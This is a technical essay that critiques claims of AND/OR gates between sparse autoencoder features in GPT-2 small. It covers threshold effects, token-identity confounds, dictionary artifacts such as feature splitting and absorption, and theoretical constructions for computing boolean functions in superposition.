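All these counts depend on the decision that a feature is on at 20% of its maximum. Suppose A and B both range from 0 to 10 and D is simply their sum, which peaks at 20 and involves no gate. Now apply two different cutoffs to all three features:

| A | B | D = A + B | D at a 20% cutoff (on from 4) | D at a 60% cutoff (on from 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
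| 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | on | off |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | on | off |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | on | on |

A and B count as on from 2 at the 20% cutoff and from 6 at the 60% cutoff, so activations of 7 or 8 are on at both. The same sum is an OR at 20% and an AND at 60%. Weak activations would produce some exceptions. For example, A = 3 with B = 0 breaks the OR at 20%, because A is on but D, also 3, is off. But if most activations are strong or zero, either rule could look nearly perfect.

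This affects the study's OR examples more than its AND examples. At the 20% cutoff, an equally weighted sum of two inputs tends to look like an OR. It would look like an AND only if the two inputs rarely fired strongly without each other. But a sum of many inputs can resemble an AND even at 20%. If six inputs each peak at 10 and sometimes all peak together, their sum peaks at 60 and must reach 12 to count as on, which takes at least two active inputs.

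### Shared causes

Even the full two-way test can't show that the model computes D from A and B. Suppose A fires on the tokens for "Estonia", "Latvia" and "Lithuania", B on those for "Estonia", "Estonian" and "Tallinn", and D on "Estonia" alone. D then fires exactly when A and B both do, so every row of the truth table is correct. But the model may compute D from the vector for "Estonia" without using the directions of A or B. This match follows from the three lists of tokens alone, so more counting can't show whether one feature helped to produce another.

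This problem is most likely in the early layers, where all the study's examples are. Cho and colleagues looked for single-token features by checking whether one word dominates a feature's strongest activations. They found 364 in GPT-2 small using their main criterion, 91% of them in layer 0, and 7,171 using their loosest. Both are small shares of the roughly 295,000 features in the twelve SAEs. But features that respond to a short list of tokens, rather than a single word, can also have a shared cause.

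They also found that 86.8% of layer-0 features have no close match in direction in layer 1, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3. Only 16.0% of layer-1 features lack such a match in layer 2. Firing patterns can still be similar between layers 0 and 1. For example, the study's "panic" feature in layer 0 has a correlation of 0.97 with its counterpart in layer 1. Two features may therefore fire on the same tokens because both can be predicted from the token's identity, even if they point in quite different directions.

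Token identity can mislead researchers in larger models too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of each feature's associated tokens into text without reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They partly explain this result with a simplified mathematical model, in which the SAE's sparsity penalty preserves a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and suppresses the more varied signal that accompanies it.

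Some of these patterns don't require a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. In many settings, a language model could label the random networks' features about as successfully as the trained ones'. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, didn't become more complex in later layers. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector and passes it on to later layers, so features that respond to the same token could imply each other across layers even if the model has learned no rule.

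### A stricter search

Most of these problems have known remedies, and together they would make the study's search considerably stricter:

1. Divide the text into two parts by document, search for candidates in one, and keep the other for a final test. Hämäläinen and Webb call this hold-out evaluation.
2. Discard downstream features that fire too rarely to support the claim. With fewer than 3,000 firings, even a perfect record can't support a necessity of 0.999. Discarding them in advance also leaves fewer comparisons to correct for.
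3. For each remaining candidate, go through the text again and count all four rows of the truth table. Check both directions of the rule, and check that each row contains enough tokens.
4. Compare the rule with the best single upstream feature, and report how much the second input adds.
5. Compare the result with a shuffled baseline that keeps each feature's firing rate and its relation to token identity.
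6. Repeat the counts at several on/off thresholds, say 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and reject a candidate that changes from an OR to an AND.
7. Test the surviving candidates once on the part of the text that the search never used.

The fifth step works better if it shuffles D's activations only among occurrences of the same token. Shuffling them over all tokens would preserve D's firing rate but destroy every other pattern, and almost any related pair would beat that baseline. Suppose the token "bank" occurs 1,000 times, with A on for 500, B for 400 and both for 200, and D is on for exactly those 200. After the same-token shuffle, D will fire on about 40 of the tokens where A and B are both on, down from all 200, so the original pattern must depend on context. If A, B and D are on for every occurrence of "Estonia", the shuffle changes nothing, and the apparent gate contains no information beyond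 the identity of the token.

The three examples that start from layer 0 could hardly pass this test, because context can't affect the upstream features there. The model might still compute D from A and B in these cases, but co-activation counts can't provide evidence that it does. Words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens also complicate the test, because a feature may respond to a token combined with the one before it. One can instead shuffle among positions that share both tokens, but many of these groups will be very small.

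We can turn the baseline into a test by repeating the shuffle many times and counting how often the shuffled data do as well as the real data. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) shows how to define p-values from randomised data so that the standard corrections for multiple testing still apply. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is far too coarse for 302 million pairs but adequate for a short list. A more demanding alternative is to rerun the whole search on each shuffled dataset, record its best score, and require the real candidates to beat nearly all of those scores. Heap and colleagues recommend randomised networks as a routine baseline. We could run the gate search on those as well, but we would have to train new SAEs.

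The final test is feasible once the list of candidates is short. For eight candidates, the number in the bound rises only from 3 to about 5.1, so establishing a necessity of 0.999 would take about 5,100 firings without an exception. At the rates on Neuronpedia, the Estonia feature would fire that many times in about 51 million tokens and the lamb feature in about 85 million. Both are less than the 100 million tokens that Balcells and colleagues used in their stability check.

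## How the feature dictionary can create or hide a gate

A candidate that passed all these checks would still relate features of one SAE to a feature of another. The rule might only describe how the two dictionaries divide up the same activations, with no gate in the layer between them. The model may also contain a gate that nobody finds because a dictionary has no feature for one of the gate's inputs.

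### A threshold inside the encoder

An SAE's encoder ends in a ReLU, so it can turn a sum into a gate by itself. Suppose the residual stream carries two orthogonal directions unchanged from one layer to the next, with strengths $a$ and $b$ that are either 0 or 1. If a downstream feature's encoder row gives both directions a weight of 1 and its bias is $-t$, the feature has the value

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - t).$$

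| a | b | f at t = 0.5 | f at t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Any $t$ between 0 and 1 gives an OR, and any $t$ between 1 and 2 gives an AND. The model has computed nothing new in either case. It copied two numbers, and the SAE, which is not part of the model, supplied the threshold. (If a feature counts as on only from 20% of its maximum, the switch from OR to AND moves down to $t$ = 0.75, where one input gives 0.25 and both give 1.25.)

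An ordinary purpose of a negative bias is to keep a feature off when its encoder row picks up only a little of many unrelated directions. Each row picks these up because 24,576 directions can't all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions.

Ablation wouldn't expose a gate of this kind. At $t$ = 1.5, removing either direction from the upstream layer turns the downstream feature off, just as it would with a gate inside the model. A better test is to feed the upstream layer's stream straight into the downstream SAE, skipping the attention and MLP blocks. If the feature still fires on the same tokens, those blocks weren't needed. Balcells and colleagues don't report this comparison. The test would suit their four examples between layers 1 and 2, where Cho and colleagues found that most features keep a close match in direction. Between layers 0 and 1 most directions change, so a feature might stop firing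 only because the layer had moved its inputs to new directions.

### Splitting one feature, or fusing two

Two dictionaries can also divide the same concepts differently. Bricken's team found that a larger dictionary often has several narrow features in place of a smaller one's single broad feature, and called this feature splitting. Their feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in layer 0 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, where an SAE has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L".

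If the upstream SAE has those two features and the downstream SAE has one feature covering both cases, the downstream feature is a perfect OR of the two, even if the model only carried a single "starts with L" direction forward. The study's "Life" example, which appears to join two tokens for the same word, fits this pattern. Splitting in the downstream SAE produces an AND instead. For example, a downstream feature for digits in base64 fires exactly when the upstream base64 and digit features both fire.

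The twelve dictionaries in the GPT-2 study are all the same size, but the one for layer 0 is much sparser than the one for layer 9. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs in Gemma, so the GPT-2 dictionaries may well split concepts to different degrees.

A narrow feature can also come from fusing two broad ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, two of which are active for a red triangle. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine. If "red" and "triangle" have orthogonal directions of length one and each has the value 1, their values sum to 2. A single "red triangle" feature, whose direction also has length one,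 reconstructs the same vector with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which cuts the penalty by 29%.

If the six-feature dictionary is used for the earlier layer and the nine-feature one for the later layer, a search would find nine ANDs with perfect truth tables. If the dictionaries are swapped, it would find six ORs, since "red" fires whenever "red circle", "red square" or "red triangle" does. The model could be carrying the same six directions forward in both cases.

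Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, tested whether SAEs learn combinations of features. Each data point combined one of two "x" directions with one of two "y" directions. They compressed the data into two dimensions with a small network and trained SAEs on the result. When both parts of a data point had the same strength, only one of five SAEs recovered any of the original directions. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations almost every time.

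Readers of the post objected that nothing in these two datasets favours the original directions over the combinations. Evan Anders accepted this and agreed that the combinations were the true features in the first dataset. The third dataset is better evidence, because 75% of its data points contained only one direction, so the SAEs trained on many examples of each direction alone. More of them recovered the original directions, but not reliably, and no learning rate or penalty consistently fixed the problem. An SAE can therefore combine directions that usually occur apart, although an experiment in two dimensions can't show how often this happens in a language model.

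Leask and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small is more directly relevant. They compared eight SAEs for the layer 8 residual stream, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and found that some features in larger dictionaries had a cosine similarity above 0.7, their threshold, with several features in a smaller one. An equal blend of two orthogonal directions just passes this threshold, with a similarity of 0.71 to each, but an equal blend of three has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so the comparison could easily miss larger combinations.

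They also trained "meta-SAEs", which treat the directions of one SAE as data and rebuild each as a sparse sum of simpler parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and such parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. If one layer's SAE had these three parts and the next layer's had the Einstein feature, that feature might look like an AND of three inputs. But Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so those three inputs can't be the full rule. Chanin and colleagues, citing an earlier account of the method, also list "starts with E" among the parts. The model could still have a representation of Einstein that it uses as a unit, even though the feature can be decomposed.

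### General features with holes in them

The sparsity penalty has a different effect when features form a hierarchy. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one feature for "short" and another for words that start with S would have to activate both on "short". It can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

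A toy experiment produced absorption using four orthogonal directions and an SAE with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction, B, occurred only if another, A, was also present, the feature for A fired only when A was present and B was absent, and the feature for B added both directions to the reconstruction. Absorption provably lowers the training loss in this setup.

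In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 3 feature detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught). But it doesn't fire on " short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar as the general feature's to a "starts with S" direction found separately with a linear classifier, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. Ablating it harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. After its "starts with S" part was removed, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

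Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one specific feature dominates. The tests covered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models but not GPT-2.

A search based on necessity can miss a gate if the upstream feature fails to fire on even a few of the tokens it should. Suppose a downstream feature for S-words in headlines fires on 5,000 tokens, 50 of which are "short". If the upstream "starts with S" feature is off on those 50, its necessity drops from 100% to 99%, below a cutoff of 99.9%. The search then rejects the gate, even though the model itself may follow the rule on all 5,000 tokens.

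Absorption can also create gates. If only the upstream SAE absorbs "short", the downstream "starts with S" feature looks like an OR of "starts with S, except short" and "short". If only the downstream SAE absorbs it, the downstream feature looks like "starts with S" AND NOT "short". The study's "sought" example, an OR of a feature for that word and one for legal or financial terms, would fit the first pattern. If the two inputs almost never fire together, absorption or splitting in the layer 3 dictionary could explain this OR without the model merging anything.

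### Inputs that the dictionary leaves out

A gate is also hidden if one of its inputs has no feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a clear case in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". One of the model's attention heads uses both names to determine where it attends, and removing the information about either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount.

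Across 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty, Makelov and colleagues found that the SAEs had a reasonably accurate feature for up to 85% of the names in Mary's role but at most 10% of those in John's. The vectors for Mary's role are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more features for John's role. The larger signal had apparently kept the SAEs from representing the smaller one, an effect the researchers call occlusion. A gate that combined the two names would therefore usually seem to have only one input.

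The same SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names, which has only two values. They spread it over ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common meaning. Suppose a downstream feature requires one of the two values, and ten upstream features divide that value evenly. Each upstream feature then has a necessity of about 10%, so a search with a cutoff of 0.999 finds none of them. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type and read from parts of attention heads, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the residual stream.

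Leask and colleagues added features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, one at a time. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve its reconstruction of the residual stream, so the smaller dictionary had missed information that the larger one captured.

### How far dictionaries agree

These problems can also vary between studies, because SAEs don't always learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from an MLP block in Llama 3 8B. The SAEs differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights, yet they shared only 30% of their features.

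Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the layer 8 stream of Pythia-160M, paired each feature with its counterpart from another seed, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. The two results are hard to compare, because one is a share of features and the other an average similarity, and Song's team chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The two teams also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU SAEs, the kind used in the GPT-2 study, than with TopK.

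Agreement also depends on how often a feature fires. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common:

| Firings per million tokens | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 0.96 |

If the pattern holds for GPT-2's SAEs, the Estonia feature, its two inputs and the lamb feature would all fall in the middle band, based on the rates listed on Neuronpedia.

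A two-input gate found with one pair of dictionaries has an exact counterpart in another pair only if both input features and the output feature reappear. In Song's data, 83% of feature pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. If each feature had an independent 83% chance of reappearing, all three would reappear 58% of the time. At the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, all three would reappear about 3% of the time. These are only rough estimates, since related features probably don't appear and disappear independently, but many gates may have no exact counterpart.

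Features that fail to reappear may still reflect consistent structure in the activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would return in a newly trained SAE, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare spellings or word forms. Together, though, they covered small subspaces that reappeared in every run, and each SAE divided those subspaces into features differently. One SAE might have separate features for "red" and "triangle" where another has "red triangle" and "red without triangle". The first SAE would contain both inputs to an AND, while the second would contain only its output.

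### Repeating the search with other dictionaries

A gate in the model shouldn't depend on which SAE is used to find it. A researcher can test this by replacing the dictionaries, finding the closest counterparts of the three features, and counting all four rows of the truth table again. Replacing one dictionary at a time also helps identify which one created a false gate. If an AND remains with several upstream SAEs but disappears with a new downstream SAE that has separate features for the two inputs, the original downstream SAE had probably merged the two inputs into one feature.

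Changing only the dictionary's random seed is too weak a test, because fusing and absorption can both lower the training loss and so may well recur with new seeds. Even the ten-way split of name order recurred across seeds and training sets more than expected by chance. A check should therefore also vary the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, though Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to remove absorption. Transcoders are also learned sparse dictionaries, so they need the same check.

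A stronger version defines the inputs without an SAE. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the "starts with S" direction. Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all sentences with a given name in a given role and subtracted the overall average. For the Estonia gate, one could label a large set of tokens by hand for "Baltic place" and "place name", find a direction for each, and see whether the rule still holds. This requires knowing in advance which concepts matter, and the chosen concepts may differ from the ones the model uses.

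If a gate fails the check, the original result can't count as evidence about the model until someone finds the rule in another form. The model may still have the gate, because a new SAE may have lost one of the inputs.

### Why a convincing description proves little

Incorrect feature labels can make a false gate look real. Balcells and colleagues found several incorrect labels by looking for pairs of features that behaved almost identically but had unrelated descriptions. GPT-3.5 had described one layer 0 feature as words related to a geographical location, possibly a country or region. The feature responds to the letters "ria", and its correlation with a "ria" feature in layer 1 is 0.992. Another feature, labeled as names followed by a country or position, responds to "aur".

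Their random samples also include pairs whose labels seem unrelated. When a layer 8 feature labeled as prayer and religious belief is on, a layer 9 feature labeled as computer programming is also on 63% of the time. A layer 0 feature labeled as the surname "Mul" has a correlation of 0.71 with a layer 1 feature labeled as the city of Varanasi. At least one label in each pair is probably wrong.

Nearly identical features can also get different labels. The "panic" feature passes from layer to layer almost unchanged, but its descriptions include "panic and anxiety", "intense fear or alarm" and "a sense of urgency or crisis". A reader could easily mistake two near-duplicate features with labels like these for separate inputs to an AND. The firing rates of the Baltic and Estonia features suggest that they may be near-duplicates too.

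You also can't learn much from a feature's label about where the feature stays off. The "starts with S" feature is off on "short", but its strongest examples don't show this. Similarly, a list of a downstream feature's strongest activations can't show whether that feature ever stays off when both inputs are on.

Balcells and colleagues read the three labels together, which makes it easy to see a connection after the fact. A fairer test would give readers only the two upstream labels and ask them to predict which unseen tokens the downstream feature fires on. A second group would get labels from randomly chosen features on the same topic. If both groups predicted equally well, the topic alone would explain why the gate made sense.

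## How one layer can compute AND and OR

Even if a gate still appears under a different dictionary, the layer between the two SAEs must be able to compute it. That requirement is easy to meet. An SAE's encoder can make a gate out of two copied numbers because it has a threshold, and each of the thousands of neurons in the model's MLP blocks has one too.

### The arithmetic of a single neuron

Let $a$ and $b$ be two upstream features that are either 0 or 1. A neuron that gives each of them a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1 computes

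$$\text{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The other two functions follow from it without any further threshold:

$$\text{OR} = a + b - \text{AND}, \qquad \text{XOR} = a + b - 2\cdot\text{AND}.$$

| a | b | a + b − 1 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a cut-off can give XOR, but a weighted sum of $a$, $b$ and AND can. After the MLP block has added AND to the residual stream, all three are there, because the stream still carries $a$ and $b$ from before. So once a later layer can read AND as a weighted sum of the stream's entries, it can read OR and XOR in the same way. This holds for every function of two boolean inputs. If $f_{10}$ is the output when only $a$ is on, and so forth, then

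$$f = f_{00} + (f_{10} - f_{00})\,a + (f_{01} - f_{00})\,b + (f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00})\cdot\text{AND}.$$

The coefficient on the product of the two inputs is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. If it is zero, the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the layer needs no gate.

An OR of two features that never fire together doesn't need a neuron. Their AND is always 0, so $a + b$ equals their OR on every token. The study's "Life" example may be a case of this. If the features sometimes fire together, the block can compute their OR with two neurons, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$.

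The formulas are exact only for zeros and ones. If $a$ is 2.5 and $b$ is 0, the AND neuron outputs 1.5, although one of its inputs is off. Small errors matter too, because a single active input brings the neuron exactly to its threshold, and any excess makes the output positive. Lowering the bias from $-1$ to $-1.5$ and doubling the output gives $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, which has the same four outputs and ignores errors of up to 0.5 when only one input is on, but doubles any error when both are on.

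GPT-2 uses a smoother curve, GELU, but this makes little difference. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the output is about −0.16 when both inputs are off, 0 when one is on and 0.84 when both are. If the weights and bias are four times as large and the output is divided by four, these values become almost exactly 0, 0 and 1.

### Neurons that multiply

Many current models, including those of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, have a different kind of MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined such neurons alongside transcoders, the sparse networks that researchers train to imitate an MLP block. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream, a gate reading $g$ and an "up" reading $u$, and outputs

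$$\sigma(g)\cdot u.$$

The curve $\sigma$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative. When $g$ is large, the output is roughly the product $g \cdot u$, and multiplying zeros and ones computes AND. With graded inputs, the product is a better AND than a thresholded sum, since a gate reading of 2.5 and an up reading of 0 give 0. But it isn't a strict AND, because readings of 10 and 0.1 give the same product as two readings of 1.

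The product is an AND of two features only if one feature supplies the gate reading and the other supplies the up reading. If a single feature contributes to both, it can activate the neuron alone. For example, a feature of strength 3 that adds 3 to each reading produces an output of 9, the square of its strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's gate and up weights are nearly orthogonal, so the two readings can at least respond to different features.

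They also found that, at high activation, a neuron is mostly sensitive to one direction in the stream, the sum of its gate and up weights. Either a detector for a single feature or an AND of two features could produce this result. The output changes with the input along $u\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}$, where $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are the neuron's two rows of weights, and $g$ and $u$ are the corresponding readings. When the two readings are about equal, this direction is close to the sum of the rows, whether one feature caused both readings or two features caused one each. To tell these cases apart, we would need tokens on which one reading is high and the other is near zero.

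The up reading can also be negative, which makes the output negative. Strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features. In principle, one neuron could compute two ANDs that share a gate.

GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so any AND in its MLP blocks has to come from a threshold on a sum.

### Bringing the inputs together

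Both kinds of neuron take input from only one token position. An attention block therefore has to copy the "legal setting" feature to the position of "evidence" before an MLP neuron can compute the AND of the two. One layer is enough because its attention block runs before its MLP block.

An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, can also combine some features. It multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on how well the two positions match, so it can add something only when the current token is of one kind and an earlier token is of another. An SAE trained on the residual stream after the layer reads the summed output of the attention and MLP blocks, so it can't show which block computed an AND or OR.

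### Computing more gates than there are neurons

Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, far too few to give each of the 302 million possible pairs of upstream features its own neuron. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how few neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features. An earlier post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, motivates the task with the car detector from vision networks.

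Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most $s$ of them are on at once, where $s$ is much smaller than $m$. A layer succeeds if, for each pair of features, some weighted sum of its neurons' outputs is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the pair's AND on every allowed input.

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. It outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if fewer than two are active. To find A AND B, the construction averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

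Suppose that ten neurons contain both, and that one of the ten also contains a third feature, C. The average depends on which features are on:

| Features on | Outputs of the ten neurons | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ten ones | 1.0 | 1 |
| A only | ten zeros | 0.0 | 0 |
| A and C | one 1, nine zeros | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | one 2, nine ones | 1.1 | 1 |

C causes an error only in the neuron that includes it, and averaging reduces that error. Each neuron helps compute many different ANDs. This uses superposition for computation, whereas earlier work had mostly studied it as a way to store features.

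The proof has each neuron include each feature with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. A given pair then shares about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ neurons, and a third feature is in only a fraction $p$ of those. As $d$ grows, that fraction shrinks. For a fixed $s$, the error is at most of the order of $\log^4 m/\sqrt{d}$, so a width of about

$$d \approx \frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

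is enough. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons, but the number of features enters only through its logarithm. One neuron per pair would need about $m^2/2$.

That result assumes that each feature has its own entry in the input vector, but features in a residual stream are more likely to be directions that overlap slightly. Hänni and colleagues show that the same weights still work if the layer first reads each feature along its own direction. The overlaps add errors, however, and the required width rises to about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. Their abstract gives a larger figure, $m^{2/3}$. If the width grows as $\sqrt{m}$, four times as many features need only twice as many neurons.

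These statements describe what happens as $m$ becomes very large, and the factors left out matter at the size of GPT-2. Suppose that A is on, B is off and 11 other features are on, which makes 12 in total, the average in layer 0 in the GPT-2 study. A neuron containing A and B outputs the number of those 11 features in its subset, which is $11p$ on average, when the right answer is 0. Keeping this error to 0.1 requires a $p$ of about 0.009. At that value, the layer needs about 12,000 neurons for a pair of features to share one on average. With 71 active features, the average in layer 9, it needs about 490,000 for the same error.

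So GPT-2 small can't be running this construction as written over all its SAE features. Computing most of the 302 million pairs would also be useless. Hänni and colleagues prove a version for a chosen list of pairs, roughly as many as there are features, which is closer to what a language model would need.

### From pairs to whole circuits

The same method works for an AND of $n$ features, with a bias of $-(n-1)$ so that a neuron responds only when at least $n$ features in its subset are on. ANDs of different sizes are enough to build any other boolean function by weighted sums. For three inputs,

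$$\text{OR} = a + b + c - ab - ac - bc + abc,$$

where $ab$ stands for $a$ AND $b$. A single layer can therefore compute any small boolean circuit, meaning a network of simple gates that feed into one another. However, the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the circuit.

Hänni and colleagues avoid that growth by using a layer of ANDs for each step. Errors would then build up from step to step, so they follow each layer of ANDs with another layer that pushes the values back towards 0 and 1. A circuit with $m$ features and $L$ steps needs $2L$ layers with a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, again ignoring logarithms, and the network is right on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. As weak evidence for error correction in a real model, they cite the observation that slightly shifting an activation vector in GPT-2 small hardly changes its outputs.

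### What the result assumes

This method works mainly because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If many were active, a typical subset would contain several of them, and the neurons would respond to every input. In longer circuits, the results of each step must also be sparse. A "not Estonia" feature would break this condition because it would be on for nearly every token, but a "Baltic place AND NOT Estonia" feature would satisfy it.

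The features must also be cleanly on or off. Hänni and colleagues require a read-off close to 0 or 1 on every input, and prove that a weaker requirement fails. If a feature counted as on whenever its reading was above zero, tokens with readings of 0.001 and −0.001 would need opposite outputs, and an MLP layer's output can't change that abruptly. SAE features take many values between zero and their maximum, so the proof doesn't apply directly to them.

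The proof also assumes that overlaps between features average out like random noise. But a trained model has one fixed set of feature directions, so if features that often occur together also have overlapping directions, the errors would be skewed the same way every time.

Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use continuous or dense features instead, and that their own view of computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

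### ANDs in a network that nobody trained

Another of their theorems makes it harder to interpret any AND found in a model's activations. A sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias already lets one read off the AND of every pair. Four neurons, with weights of +1 or −1, are enough to show how:

| Weight on a | Weight on b | Sign in the read-off | Output, both on | Output, only a on | Output, only b on |
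|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | + | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-off adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. The total is 2 when both features are active and 0 when only one or neither is, so dividing by two gives an AND. For graded inputs, the same calculation gives the smaller of $a$ and $b$, so one strong input can't produce a large output alone. A large random layer contains many neurons of all four types for every pair of features. Other active features disturb the individual outputs, but the disturbances largely cancel.

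Such a layer computes these ANDs without being designed or trained to, and later layers need not use them. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a direction that tracks a concept may play no part in the model's later computation, and that the same may be true of SAE features. Heap and colleagues' results on language models with random weights are consistent with this.

### What small networks learn

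A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on boolean formulas and read their weights directly, without an SAE.

They propose that networks compute through "feature channel coding". To compute $x_3$ AND $x_6$, for example, a network gives both inputs positive weights on the same set of neurons, which is the code for that clause, and each neuron applies a threshold to the sum. Different clauses can share some neurons as long as their codes don't overlap too much. The codes resemble the random subsets above, except that training selects them.

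One of their networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output. It had to learn a formula made of eight ANDs joined by ORs, with each input in exactly one AND. Each neuron that raised the output had almost identical weights for the two inputs of each AND. The input $x_3$ shared six neurons with $x_{11}$, which was in the same AND, but only two with $x_4$, which was in a different one. Another neuron, which lowered the output, helped to cancel the false signal from those two. The neurons applied a soft threshold by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - b)$, with $b$ learned in training.

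The pattern was regular enough that Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the weights. They ignored the signs and matched each input to the other input with the most similar weights. This identified nearly all the pairs correctly in networks trained on enough data to learn their formulas well. No one has described a comparable result for GPT-2, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

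In a larger experiment, they gave networks formulas with up to 64 clauses of four inputs each. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, each clause had a full code (positive weights on all four inputs) on about 14 of the neurons that raised the output. Random signs would have given about two. But codes take up space. Let $j$ be the number of hidden neurons, $\ell$ the number of inputs and $k$ the number of clauses. About half the neurons raised the output, and about half of their weights were positive, which leaves $j\ell/4$ positive weights. Each full code entry uses four of them, so a clause gets about

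$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

neurons. With 32 of each, that is two. The networks began to make errors at about this point, when there were as many clauses as hidden neurons, and found no other way to solve the task.

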